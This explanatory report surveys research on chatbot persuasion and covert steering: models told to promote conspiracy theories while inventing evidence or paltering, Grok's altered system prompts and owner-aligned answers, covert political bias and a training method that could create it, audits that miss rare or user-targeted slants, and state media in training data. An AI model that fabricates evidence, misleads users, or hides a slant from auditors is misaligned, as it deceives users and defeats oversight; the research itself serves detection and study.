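In June 2026 *Science*, which had published the study, warned readers about problems with the study's data. Phelan explains in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the researchers had applied their screening criteria inconsistently and that a coding error had added stray rows to the public dataset. In September Costello, Pennycook and Rand posted corrected data. The main analyses now cover 2,044 people instead of 2,190, and the reduction is still about 20%. In Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*, Brendan Nyhan, a political scientist not involved in the study, said that he and his students had reproduced the result in two experiments.

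The original team, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), then investigated why it works in *Just the Facts*, removing one possible cause at a time in experiments with 2,193 people. The effect held up when they warned participants that the AI would try to change their minds, when they halved the length of its replies, and when they replaced the conversation with a single tailored message. It shrank substantially only when they told the model to persuade without facts or arguments.

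That is encouraging if the facts are real, but the same method might work just as well with invented ones.

### Models told to argue for conspiracy theories

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested this with 3,996 Americans in four experiments, reported in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. The January version, *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, covered the first three experiments, and a July revision added the fourth.

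Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it between 25 and 75 on a 100-point scale. Starting near the middle left room for belief to rise or fall, and avoided comparing committed believers with committed sceptics, who differ in many other ways. The researchers then randomly assigned participants to a model that argued for the theory or one that argued against it. In every experiment except the third, the researchers allowed the model to invent evidence. An automated fact-check later rated 91% of the theories false.

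| Model | Shift toward the theory when arguing for it, in points | Shift away when arguing against it, in points | False claims when arguing for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | 13.6 | 12.1 | 26.5% |
| GPT-4o, standard | 11.9 | 12.9 | 22.8% |
| GPT-4o, told to be accurate | 4.6 | 11.0 | 5.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 | 40.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 | 88.6% |
| Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 | 82.1% |

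Without the accuracy instruction, truth had no consistent advantage. In the first two experiments, the difference between how far people moved toward the theories and how far they moved away from them was small enough to be due to chance. In the fourth, Claude and Grok moved people somewhat further toward the theories than away from them, while Gemini did the reverse. The standard GPT-4o followed the instruction to promote a theory in 97% of conversations, so its safeguards made almost no difference. One participant's confidence that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behavior rose from 49% to 99% after a conversation in which GPT-4o made up evidence for it.

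Making more false claims doesn't seem to have made the models more persuasive. Gemini made false claims at about twice Claude's rate but changed people's views less. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, but this fits the earlier suggestion that accuracy falls as persuasion rises as a by-product of models making more claims.

The debunking model was more likely than the misleading one to change someone's mind outright, which the averages don't show. In the first experiment, 16% of the people who heard arguments against their theory moved at least 40 points, compared with 7% of those who heard arguments for it. The misleading model shifted many people's beliefs slightly.

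In the first experiment, trust in AI rose by 0.52 points on a seven-point scale after a conversation with a model that misled participants by promoting a theory, and by 0.37 points after one with a model that debunked it. Participants also rated the misleading model's arguments as stronger and more informative, and thought the two models were about equally unbiased. Costello and colleagues suggest that the misleading model seemed friendlier because it was agreeing with participants, who already half believed their theories. The difference in trust is small, and in the second experiment it could be due to chance. Even so, a controller whose model lied this way would have little reason to fear that users would trust the model less.

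### Corrections and sharing

The researchers couldn't ethically leave people believing what the model had told them. Everyone who had heard arguments for a theory read a notice that the AI might have used false information, then talked with a second model that had the transcript and rebutted the false claims. In the first experiment, this lowered belief by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below its starting level. The participant who had been 99% sure about the aircraft was 10% sure afterward.

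So the new beliefs were easy to reverse, at least within minutes and for people who had just learned that they had probably been deceived. Users of a covertly slanted chatbot would not be told this, and anyone correcting them would usually not know what the chatbot had said.

In the fourth experiment, participants also wrote an imaginary social media post about their theory, before and after the conversation, and rated how likely they would be to share it. After a debunking conversation, the share of people who would post in favor of the theory fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share who would post against it rose by 22.2. Promoting the theory had much less effect. With Claude and Grok, the share who would post in favor rose by just under nine points, which could be chance. The researchers think people are more careful about what they say in public because sharing something false can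 damage their reputation.

If real posts follow the same pattern, false beliefs from chatbots would spread less from person to person than corrections would. That would hinder a propagandist who relies on people passing a story on. It would matter less to whoever controls a popular chatbot, since they can reach each user directly. Many people could also hold a false belief that few of them ever post about.

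### An accuracy instruction and a model that refused

In the third experiment, the researchers no longer allowed GPT-4o to invent evidence and told it to use only accurate and truthful arguments. Debunking worked about as well as before, but the effect of promoting a theory fell by nearly two-thirds, to 4.6 points.

In about 15% of the conversations promoting a theory, the model didn't argue for it. Often it presented accurate information and ended up arguing against the theory, and these conversations lowered belief by 14.4 points on average. In the rest, the model argued for the theory and kept 64% of its earlier effect, or roughly 7.6 points.

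It did this mostly with true statements, like the answer about June 1989 that mentions only the soldiers who died. This is called paltering, and it is hard to prevent by telling a model to be accurate or by fact-checking one sentence at a time. Costello and colleagues did not preregister this experiment, but the drop is large.

GPT-5.2, the other model in the fourth experiment, needed no such instruction. It complied in only 21% of conversations when told to promote a theory and allowed to invent evidence. It argued against the theory in 62.5%, and belief fell by 14.0 points. OpenAI had evidently trained the model in a way the other three developers had not, so companies can build a strong preference for accuracy into a capable model.

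But whoever controls the model can remove both protections. The accuracy instruction was a few lines in a system prompt, so anyone who can edit the prompt can delete it. GPT-5.2's resistance came from its training, so it also restrains companies that build products on the model and can change only the prompt. OpenAI, though, could train the next version differently, and people who hold an open-weight model can often remove such safeguards themselves. These results are therefore reassuring about outsiders who misuse an honest company's model, but much less so about a company or government that wants its own model to mislead.

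### Questions with a right answer

Conspiracy theories may be an unusually hard test for true claims, because few people can check what happened at a military base or inside a government. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) used questions on subjects such as physics and probability, which a person can partly reason out. A model or another participant argued for an answer, sometimes a right one and sometimes a wrong one.

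Participants who were confident in their original answers were persuaded more often by arguments for the right answer than by arguments for a wrong one. Human persuaders succeeded 65% of the time when arguing for the right answer and 33% when arguing for a wrong one. GPT-5 succeeded 78% and 63% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance. The gap may be smaller for GPT-5 because it can build a plausible case for almost anything, but the experiment was too small to confirm that GPT-5 and the humans differed.

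Another of the experiments tested how a model's track record affects its persuasiveness. Participants discussed four questions with a model that was either always right or always wrong. On a fifth question, the model argued against a correct answer that the participant had given confidently.

| | After four right answers | After four wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Participants learned the correct answers | 67% gave up their correct answer | 21% gave it up |
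| Participants did not learn them | 38% | 48% |

People who found out that the model had been wrong became much harder to mislead. Those who didn't find out were no more resistant to a model that had been wrong every time than to one that had been right. The 67% result is a small-scale example of the danger Barnes warned about in 2021, that of a trusted assistant. Users soon find out whether a chatbot's recipes work, but not whether its account of a distant war was true.

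### Hearing both sides

In *Language models are persuasive*, Stafford is reassured by the idea that people persuaded in one direction will probably also encounter attempts to persuade them in the other. Two experiments tested whether hearing both sides brings people closer to the truth.

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) had 68 people, half with mainstream views and half sceptics, judge factual claims about COVID-19. In some sessions, a single AI adviser argued for an answer that was right about half the time. In others, two advisers argued against each other, and the participant could question both. The paper's figures can be combined to give separate results for single advisers arguing for the right answer and those arguing for the wrong one.

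| Advisers | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| One, arguing for the right answer | 62% | 84% |
| One, arguing for the wrong answer | 61% | 37% |
| Two, one on each side | 63% | 70% |

Honest advisers helped participants about as much as dishonest ones hurt them. When advisers disagreed with participants, true claims were more persuasive than false ones, with right advisers changing 75% of wrong minds and wrong advisers changing 51% of right ones. But most participants started out right, so dishonest advisers had more people to mislead than honest ones had to correct. Hearing both sides was less useful than hearing only an honest adviser but far better than hearing only a dishonest one, so a second opinion limits the harm for people who can't tell which kind of adviser they have.

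The other experiment is less conclusive. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, asked people about little-known scientific and technological developments. Reading a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 raised the share of correct answers from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser left it about the same (51.3% before and 48.8% after). However, people who start below 50% on a two-choice question would improve by guessing. The percentages imply about 92 readers in the debate group, too few to show that 57.6% is better than guessing. When other AI models judged the debates, the results were mixed, so asking a chatbot to weigh both sides may not help much.

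In both studies, the researchers gave each person both sides of the same question, from equally capable advisers. A market with several chatbots doesn't do this, because a user has to think of asking a second one and has little reason to if the first answer seemed fine.

The second chatbot's controller must also have a reason to disclose what the first chatbot left out. *Emergent Alignment via Competition* (2025), a theoretical paper, shows that competition can force AI advisers with their own agendas to be fully informative. A power company's chatbot might omit the cost of storing nuclear waste, but a gas company's chatbot would readily mention it. Competition doesn't help when every controller wants to omit the same information.

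Competing for users can also reward disinformation. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small open-weight models on the preferences of simulated audiences, which read two competing messages and picked one. The trained models won more simulated votes, but the share of their campaign messages containing disinformation rose from 5.7% to about 7% for one model and from 5.1% to 6.4% for the other, although they were instructed to stay truthful. On social media posts, disinformation more than doubled for the first model and fell for the second. Another AI model played the audiences, so real voters might choose differently. But neither competitor could rebut the other's claims, and in that respect the setup resembles chatbots competing for users more closely than a debate does.

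## Whether a developer can steer a model's answers unnoticed

Few users check an answer that seems fine, so a hidden slant may last until an outsider finds it. Even an obvious slant may be an unintended result of training.

### Why one answer doesn't reveal intent

Suppose a user asks a chatbot about immigration and gets three paragraphs on the strain on public services and one sentence on the benefits to employers. The developer may have ordered that emphasis, or it may have come from the training text, from raters who happened to prefer such answers, or from the way the user phrased the question.

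Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Framing the Narrative*, asked ten models pairs of questions that differed only in loaded terms, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". Swapping the terms made open-weight models switch sides in 16.9% of pairs and closed models in 4.2%. Models also shifted toward users' politics when users stated them. Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, attributes this shift to post-training, because human raters tend to prefer replies that agree with them.

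Developers can also slant a model's answers without intending to. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Fulay and others in which training models to be truthful made them lean left. It also cites Rozado, who used light retraining to move models to whatever point on the political spectrum he chose. A left-leaning answer could therefore come from a developer who wanted accuracy or from one who wanted to influence voters. Phan and colleagues report that leading models' answers to charged political questions are often indistinguishable from those of a model instructed to look neutral while pushing a partisan view.

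Evidence that a developer intended to steer a model's answers has to come from outside the answers, such as from a published or leaked prompt, an admission by the company, or a change that follows orders from the company's owner. Grok's history in 2025 includes all of these.

### Grok's changed instructions in 2025

Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's AI company xAI, replies to users publicly on his social network, X. Because xAI let users read Grok's system prompt, several X users were able to find an instruction in it in February 2025 to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation." Fortune (2025) reports that Igor Babuschkin, an xAI cofounder, blamed an employee who had changed the prompt without asking anyone. The company removed the line. When Euronews (2025) checked in early March, Grok named Musk as the biggest spreader of disinformation on X.

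*xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (The Decoder, 2025) reports that by April Grok no longer repeated its earlier criticism of Musk and Trump, although xAI maintained that the prompt hadn't changed. The Decoder suspected retraining or some other hidden control. An ordinary update could have had the same effect by accident, and outsiders couldn't tell which had happened. When someone asked for more openness about controls other than the prompt, Babuschkin replied, "Good point".

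At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on May 14, someone altered Grok's prompt again. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025) reports that a baseball podcast asked about a shortstop's statistics and got an off-topic answer. Another user asked about a picture of a dog and received a long reply about killings of white farmers in South Africa. Aric Toler, a *New York Times* reporter, documented the pattern the same day. On May 15, Grok also cast doubt on the figure of six million Jews killed in the Holocaust. According to The Decoder, this may have been a side effect, since the altered prompt reportedly told Grok to distrust "mainstream narratives."

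xAI called the change unauthorized and restored the old prompt. It promised to publish all its system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, to review changes more strictly and to monitor Grok's answers around the clock. But it never released the altered text itself, as Kröger and Barkett (2025), in *Don't Change My View*, point out.

In June, Grok wrote in reply to a question that right-wing political violence in America tends to be deadlier than left-wing violence. Musk accused it of "parroting legacy media" and promised a fix. Over the July 4 weekend, xAI instructed Grok to assume that viewpoints from the media are biased and not to avoid politically incorrect claims, according to PolitiFact. Within days, Grok posted antisemitic remarks, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler".

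xAI apologized and gave a different cause. It blamed a code update on the night of July 7 that had accidentally brought back old instructions and stayed live for 16 hours, as quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). Both explanations may be partly right.

The *New York Times* then put 41 political questions to Grok under the different system prompts that xAI had used over time, as described in The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*. In May, Grok had declined to name the side responsible for more political violence since 2016. Under the July 6 prompt, it named the left. By July 11, more than half the answers had moved to the right, especially on government and the economy. About a third, mostly on social issues such as abortion, had moved to the left, according to the *Times* passage quoted in FlowingData's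 *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). A version of Grok for businesses, which ran without these instructions, gave much more neutral answers. The prompts clearly changed Grok's political answers, but they were an imprecise way to move them all to the right, if that was the aim.

Musk's own posts are the best evidence that some of the changes were deliberate. When Grok called misinformation the greatest threat to Western civilization, he promised to "fix that by morning", and Grok's answer changed to low fertility rates, an issue he campaigns on (WVPE, *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself*, 2025).

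Grok 4, released on July 9, is harder to interpret. The Decoder's *xAI says Grok 4 is no longer searching for Musk's views* reports that the model searched for Musk's opinions before answering contentious questions, although its published prompt asked for sources representing all sides. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), xAI said the model had reasoned that it had no opinion of its own and was built by xAI, so it looked up what the company or Musk had said. xAI then added a line to the prompt requiring answers based on independent analysis. If this explanation is right, the slant closely matched the owner's views even though nobody ordered it.

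Outsiders caught the May change within a day, and the July posts led xAI to switch Grok off within 16 hours. Both cases were unusually easy to catch because the answers were bizarre or hateful and Grok had posted them where millions of people could compare them. A subtler change to a chatbot that answers in private would be harder to catch, and any changes that nobody noticed are missing from the list of known incidents.

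### Later and quieter cases

A later change to Grok became known only because a researcher was looking for it. Timoneda held 7,500 scripted conversations with six companies' AI systems. In each, an invented user revealed a political identity through small talk, asked a political question and pressed twice for a direct answer. Grok 3 had agreed with both liberal and conservative users about abortion, but Grok 4.3 agreed only with conservative ones. The average position stayed flat between the two versions, so an audit that tracked only the average would have missed the change. The conversations can't show whether xAI intended it.

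The other systems also varied in how they treated users. On abortion, GPT agreed with every kind of user, while Google's Gemma took no position with anyone. Claude took a position with strongly conservative users 35% of the time and almost never with others.

A company may also steer answers to protect its own reputation. In October 2026, Ofonagoro reported a case of steering by omission at another developer in *WhatsApp's Hidden AI Instructions Told Chatbot Not to Mention Privacy Complaints*. An instruction to omit something produces no strange answers for users to share.

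### Bias that shows only when answers are compared

Phan and colleagues look for what they call covert political bias, meaning differences in tone, emphasis or willingness to help that appear only when someone compares a model's answers about the left with its answers about the right. When they asked GPT-5.5 to criticize Christianity, it produced a long list of harms and attributed them to the religion and its institutions. When they made the same request about Islam, it declined to write a "blanket attack" and offered criticisms of particular governments and movements. A reader who saw only one of the answers might find it reasonable.

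Their test uses 50 matched subjects, such as Obama and Reagan, or gun control and Second Amendment rights. The model argues for and against each. Another model compares the two answers for uneven framing, using a list of 38 techniques that includes selective evidence and one-sided caveats. It also scores each answer for helpfulness. The researchers use both scores because a model could look balanced by refusing everything, or look helpful by writing propaganda for whichever side the user requests.

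| Model | Balanced framing | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 47.4% | 87.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.5% | 72.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 38.0% | 76.3% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 33.2% | 78.8% |
| Mistral Medium 3.5 | 31.1% | 82.9% |
| Grok 4.3 | 25.2% | 71.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 20.9% | 51.6% |
| Qwen3-14B after training | 61.5% | 95.1% |

The last row shows the effect of a training method that Phan and colleagues designed to reduce the bias. For each topic, they generated one left-leaning and one right-leaning answer. A judging model rated each of Qwen's new answers from 1 (like the left-leaning example) to 5 (like the right-leaning one), and training gave the highest reward to a 3. They multiplied this reward by a helpfulness score, so a refusal received no reward even if it sounded neutral. About 1,000 prompts were enough to nearly triple the framing score of a small open-weight model.

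A developer could presumably use the same method to create a slant, by giving the highest reward to a 2 or a 4. Phan and colleagues didn't test this, but nothing in the procedure requires the target to be the midpoint. The model would then be slanted without any suspicious instruction in its prompt.

The scores depend on debatable choices. Obama and Reagan did different things in office, so a fair critic wouldn't treat them identically, and somebody has to decide how much difference is fair. GPT-5.5 assigned the framing scores and was also one of the models tested, though the ranking held up with other judges. The researchers warn that the midpoint between two political camps isn't necessarily what most people think.

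### Advice that leans toward the model's own pick

People also ask chatbots for advice. Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026), in *Advising or Convincing?*, tested how six models advise users on 220 questions with no correct answer, such as whether to cancel student debt and whether to stand up as soon as a plane lands. They first forced each model to choose a side. Then, in new conversations, they posed as users who leaned one way or the other and wanted help thinking it through.

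They scored each reply from −4 (strongly against the model's own pick) to +4 (strongly for it). Let *a* be the score when the user leans toward the model's pick, and *b* the score when the user leans the other way. Then

influence of the model's pick = (*a* + *b*) ÷ 2, and influence of the user's view = (*a* − *b*) ÷ 2.

A model that agrees with everyone scores 4 and −4, so its own pick has an influence of 0 and the user's view has an influence of 4. A model that recommends its own pick to everyone scores 4 both times, so its pick has an influence of 4 and the user's view has an influence of 0. If the scores are 3 and −1, the model mostly follows the user but its pick still has an influence of 1.

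When the researchers asked for the best case for a given side, the requested side had an average influence of 3.87, and the models' own picks had almost none. When the simulated users instead wanted help thinking a question through, replies criticized the user's position one-sidedly 46% of the time if the model had picked the other side and 16% if it had picked the same one. The model didn't disclose a view of its own in 85% of the critical replies. Claude Sonnet 5 disclosed one in 42% of its critical replies and Grok 4.6 in 1%.

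The models differed most on public policy. GPT-5.6 Terra and two others mostly followed the user, Grok argued for its own choice, and Claude Sonnet 5 and Muse Glimmer reached no verdict in about 88% of replies. But when forced to choose, Muse took a strong position on 73% of the policy questions and Claude on 4%. So a chatbot that is noncommittal in conversation may or may not have a strong leaning that a later change could bring out.

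Pradhan and colleagues show that advice from several large companies' products can lean toward one side in a way users can't see in a single reply, and a deliberate tilt of the same size would look the same. The researchers call these tilts covert steering, but their results don't show that any developer chose them. A forced choice also isn't a belief, and they worded each kind of request in only one way.

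### Whether a slant changes what people decide

Several experiments have found that a biased assistant changes people's opinions or choices. *Unknown Unknowns* (Srivastav, Pape and Schönherr, 2026) describes one in which Jakesch and others gave people a writing assistant that favored one viewpoint. The assistant changed both what people wrote and what they thought afterwards. Pradhan and colleagues cite an experiment by Fisher and others, *Biased AI can influence political decision-making*, among the evidence that a model's advice changes people's judgments even when they know it comes from a machine.

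Models may have such effects without anyone steering them. Potter and others found that 18 models favored Biden over Trump. According to Phan and colleagues, a brief conversation with a model in that study of 935 voters reduced stated support for Trump among roughly 20% of his supporters. That figure doesn't show how far their support fell, or how many would have given a lower answer the second time anyway. Pradhan and colleagues cite another study, by Aldahoul and others, which found that the effect of ordinary conversation can be too small to detect.

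The most striking result, from work rather than politics, is an Anthropic study described in Lasser (2026), *Will we soon vote on system prompts for governments?* Experts working with an AI agent followed its hidden bias 86% of the time, when chance would give 50%. The task was low-stakes and fairly free of values, and Lasser expects people to resist more when a decision matters to them. Still, the effect was much larger than the faint one from the secretly instructed chatbot in the eight-week field experiment, probably because the agent was helping with the same decision it was steering.

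### Whether an audit would catch it

Kröger and Barkett adapted a statistical test, first designed to detect stolen system prompts, to check whether a chatbot's answers on a sensitive topic have changed. It needs no access to the model's weights or instructions:

1. The auditor writes a few open questions on the topic, asks each one several times, and stores the answers.
2. Later, the auditor asks the same questions again the same number of times.
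3. A program turns every answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then averages the old lists and the new lists and measures how similar the two averages are.
4. For each question, the program shuffles the old and new answers together, splits them at random into two groups and measures the similarity again. It repeats this many times.
5. If fewer than 5% of the random splits are as dissimilar as the real one, the auditor concludes that something has changed.

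A chatbot rarely gives the same answer twice, so a comparison between two dates needs several answers from each. With one question and three answers from each date, there are 20 ways to split the six answers between the dates. Even if the old and new answers have nothing in common, the real split and the same split with the dates swapped will be equally extreme. That is two splits out of 20, or 10%, which is too high to rule out chance. With four answers from each date, there are 70 splits, and the share falls to about 3%.

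In the hardest experiment, the altered prompt gave the model a belief in a conspiracy theory and told it not to mention that belief. The auditors asked only general political questions. Across three models, the test detected 185 of 186 changes and wrongly flagged two of 114 comparisons where nothing had changed. It also detected a conservative Christian slant added to Grok 4's real prompt in all 37 trials, though every trial used the same slant.

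Even a spelling mistake in a prompt can set off the test, and many routine updates probably would too. An auditor who checked 20 topics every week at the 5% threshold would expect about one false alarm a week. The test detects a change but doesn't show which way the answers moved. The experiments covered only changes to prompts. Because the method needs answers from before the change, it can't catch a slant that a model has had since its release.

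An auditor who doesn't have earlier answers has to read the current ones for signs of manipulation. Srivastav and colleagues tested how well AI judges do this, using responses to 4,000 prompts. About half of the responses contained a deliberate and fairly obvious hidden aim. The judges did much better when they knew what kind of aim to look for. OpenAI's o3 missed 22% of the manipulative responses when given a description of the specific aim, and 52% when given only a general instruction to look for manipulation. Claude Opus 4 missed very few under the general instruction, but it also flagged 66% of the harmless responses. Newer and more capable models weren't reliably better.

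Slanting is harder to detect reliably when it is rare. Suppose a chatbot slants 3.4% of its conversations, the rate in the field experiment. Suppose also that a judge performs as well as GPT-4.1 did when it was given the aim, catching 88% of slanted responses and wrongly flagging 10% of clean ones. Of 10,000 conversations, 340 are slanted, and the judge flags 299 of them. It also flags 966 of the 9,660 clean ones, so about three-quarters of the conversations it flags are clean.

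An auditor could still detect the slant by comparing the share of conversations flagged for each version of the chatbot. This judge would flag 12.7% of conversations with the slanted version and 10% with an unslanted one, and about 2,200 conversations with each would usually be enough to detect the difference. But only the developer is likely to have both versions. Srivastav and colleagues conclude that bans on manipulative AI, such as the one in the EU's AI Act, assume an ability to detect manipulation that auditors don't yet have.

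Most audits also use fresh accounts, whereas a chatbot may remember the people who regularly use it. A developer that slanted answers only for some kinds of user could pass any audit that didn't include those users. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), from Princeton's research center CITP, describes a study in which 160 people asked ChatGPT the same election questions from their own accounts in the last days before the 2026 midterms, twice with its memory on and twice with it off.

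### What developers publish, and what it leaves open

Some developers publish documents on how their models should behave. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution*, from January 2026, explains why Claude should act in certain ways and keeps firm rules for a few high-stakes matters. Anthropic also uses it in training the model. In October 2026 OpenAI reorganized its equivalent, the Model Spec, around five values, one of which is honesty and transparency.

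Critics can hold a company to these documents. If Claude or ChatGPT turned out to have secret political instructions, the company couldn't claim that it had always meant the product to work that way. But the documents describe intentions, and a model can fall short of them without anyone at the company knowing. Broad values are also harder to enforce than narrow rules. An outsider can easily show that a chatbot broke a rule against endorsing candidates, but would struggle to show that a selective answer about tax policy was dishonest.

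Developers also publish tests for political bias. Anthropic's measures whether a model treats matching requests from opposite political sides alike, and OpenAI's uses about 500 prompts with different degrees of political slant. When Phan and colleagues ran Anthropic's test on other companies' models, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 91%, GPT-5.5 90%, DeepSeek V4 Pro 82% and Grok 4.3 53%. The test can therefore reveal when a model helps one side more than the other.

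A high score for even-handedness doesn't rule out bias. GPT-5.5 scored 90% on even-handedness but 38% on balanced framing, since a model can help both sides and still describe one more kindly. All six models in the study by Pradhan and colleagues could argue either side on request, which is roughly what Anthropic's test measures, yet their advice still favored one side. Timoneda adds that the companies' tests vary the slant of the question but not the identity of the user, so they can't detect a model that treats liberals and conservatives differently.

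Improving one measure can also worsen another. Phan and colleagues gave Claude models Anthropic's published even-handedness instructions. The models' answers became more balanced in their framing, but less helpful by about the same amount.

xAI's published prompts are easier to check than a statement of values, because anyone can read them and rerun old questions under them, as the *New York Times* did. They are no help with a slant that comes from training. Grok's answers about Musk softened in April 2025 under a prompt that xAI described as unchanged, and three months later Grok 4 was looking up his opinions under a prompt that didn't mention them.

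## How states shape model answers through media, law and pressure

A government can influence what chatbots say without owning an AI company or changing a model itself. Its state media may supply much of the text that models learn from, and its laws can forbid developers to let a model write certain things. Foreign developers may also avoid helping people criticize a government that punishes criticism, even without being asked.

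### State news in the training text

The Chinese government scripts or curates much of the political news that the country's papers and websites publish. Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) call this news state-coordinated media. Their paper, *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models*, published in *Nature* in May, presents six studies of whether such media ends up in models' training text and changes their answers.

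The researchers first searched CulturaX, a public collection of multilingual web text that developers use for training. They used shared five-word sequences to match 3.1 million of its Chinese documents to scripted news articles or to articles from Xuexi Qiangguo, the Communist Party's study app. These matches make up only 1.64% of the Chinese documents, but that is about 41 times the share from Chinese-language Wikipedia. Among documents that mention political leaders or institutions, the share was as high as 24%. A model trained on CulturaX could therefore get a good part of its information about Xi Jinping from the Chinese government, while almost all of its information about topics such as cooking and football would come from other sources.

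Companies like OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish their training text, so the researchers tested the companies' models for traces of state-coordinated media. They gave each model the first half of a distinctive phrase from that media and checked whether it could supply the rest. The models did so 3–10% of the time, at least as often as for phrases from ordinary web pages. Guesses would not match the exact wording that often, so the models had very probably seen these phrases in training. But the phrases may have come from blogs or foreign news sites that quoted the official text, so the test doesn't show that any company collected pages from state outlets.

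Messing, one of the researchers, repeated the test on 2026 models and found much higher completion rates. The comparison is not exact because, as *Memorization Evidence* explains, the newer models also received an instruction to continue the text without comment.

Waight and colleagues tested whether Chinese state media in training data changes a model's answers. They took Llama 2 13B, an open-weight model from Meta whose training data had included little or no such material, and continued its pre-training on extra documents. They trained some copies on scripted news, some on other state-controlled news and some on general Chinese web text. After only 6,400 scripted documents, the model answered questions in Chinese about China's leaders, institutions and politics more favorably to the government than the original did in nearly 80% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no change.

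The other two kinds of text moved the answers in the same direction, but less far, according to *How state coordinated media exposure during pretraining shapes model responses*. The effect also spread to languages the documents weren't written in, most strongly to Japanese and traditional Chinese, which share many characters with the training text.

The researchers also asked the model, in Chinese, whether China is an autocracy. The original model said it was, while a copy trained on 64,000 scripted documents replied that China's socialist system is a form of democracy.

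This is the only one of the six studies that shows a causal effect, because the researchers changed the training text themselves and compared the result with an unchanged model. It shows that state-coordinated text can shift a model's answers, but it does not measure how far such text has shifted the answers of ChatGPT or Claude. Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs* cautions that recently added documents influence a model more than earlier ones. A commercial developer mixes state news with other training text and then puts the model through post-training, which could weaken the effect or leave it unchanged.

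### The same question in two languages

If commercial models have absorbed Chinese state media, they should describe China's government more favorably in Chinese than in English. Nine annotators compared pairs of GPT-3.5 answers, one originally in Chinese and one in English, without knowing which was which. They rated the Chinese answer more favorable 75.3% of the time. They found no meaningful difference for questions that weren't about China, so GPT-3.5 wasn't just more positive about everything in Chinese.

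The researchers found the same gap when AI models did the judging and when the questions came from real users. *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’* (Osmonbekov, 2026) gives figures from 68.8% for Claude Sonnet to 88.2% for Claude Opus. The difference in wording can be slight. *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech* (Tang, 2026) reports that when asked in English whether China is a democracy, ChatGPT said it isn't generally considered one, but when asked in Chinese, it said the answer depends on how you define democracy.

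The last study extended the comparison to 37 countries, chosen because each is home to most of the world's speakers of its main language, so one government's media policy affects much of the text in that language. A model answered about 135 political questions on each country, once in English and once in the local language. The less free the press, the more often the local-language answer was more favorable to the people in power than the English one. In countries with a free press, the two answers differed little, and the local one was sometimes slightly more critical.

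Messing's rerun on newer models found that this favorable tilt was stronger for countries with less press freedom. The correlation was −0.89, which means press freedom statistically accounts for about four-fifths of the variation between countries (r² = 0.79). The rerun left out any question that a model refused in either language (*Cross-National Audit*). DeepSeek V4 Pro refused about a third of the questions and GPT-5.5 only 2.5%, so the result covers a much narrower set of questions for some models than for others.

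A correlation this strong still doesn't show that state media caused the tilt. Timoneda and others found that models tend to agree with users who state their politics. A question in Vietnamese suggests that the user lives in Vietnam, and a model might favor the government for that reason alone. *An Analysis of Chinese Censorship Bias in LLMs* compares answers in simplified characters, which mainland China uses, with answers in the traditional characters used in Taiwan and Hong Kong. All the models it tested showed signs of censorship bias. The cause is therefore unlikely to be the Chinese language itself, but it could be either text from the mainland or a tendency of models to tailor answers to mainland readers.

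The first explanation is more likely, because the Llama experiment shows that the proposed mechanism works, and the text is known to be in at least one public training collection. The language gap also appears in models from several companies, which would be a strange coincidence if each company had introduced it separately.

None of this is steering, if steering means deliberately changing a model. Waight and colleagues found no evidence that governments had tried to influence chatbots. China built its media system to manage what its own citizens read, and foreign companies then collected the text it produced. The effect on someone who reads only Chinese is much the same whether or not anyone intended it.

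Developers could weaken the effect. Carlos Carrasco-Farré, a researcher at Esade Business School quoted by Tang, suggests that they avoid treating thousands of copies of a state narrative as independent sources, and that they test their models in several languages. Developers already remove duplicates from training text, but slightly reworded newspaper versions of the same script may get past those filters. Removing the copies also wouldn't make up for articles that were never written because of censorship.

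### Pages written for chatbots to repeat

Anyone who understands how models learn can also publish text in the hope that chatbots will use it. The text might enter the next round of training, but web search can bring it into answers sooner.

When chatbots search the web, state media have an advantage that no government had to arrange. Many prominent Western news sites charge for access and block AI companies' crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, because those companies don't pay for the material. State outlets are free, so chatbots can cite propaganda more easily than much of the journalism that might contradict it. FDD's *AI Amplified Narratives* (2026), a study by an American think tank, argues that chatbots often direct users to state media for this reason.

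The best-known suspected case of planting is the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin websites that publishes huge numbers of articles and has few human readers. Some researchers think chatbots are the intended audience. Others doubt it has had much influence and think chatbots cite it mainly on subjects that hardly anyone else has written about.

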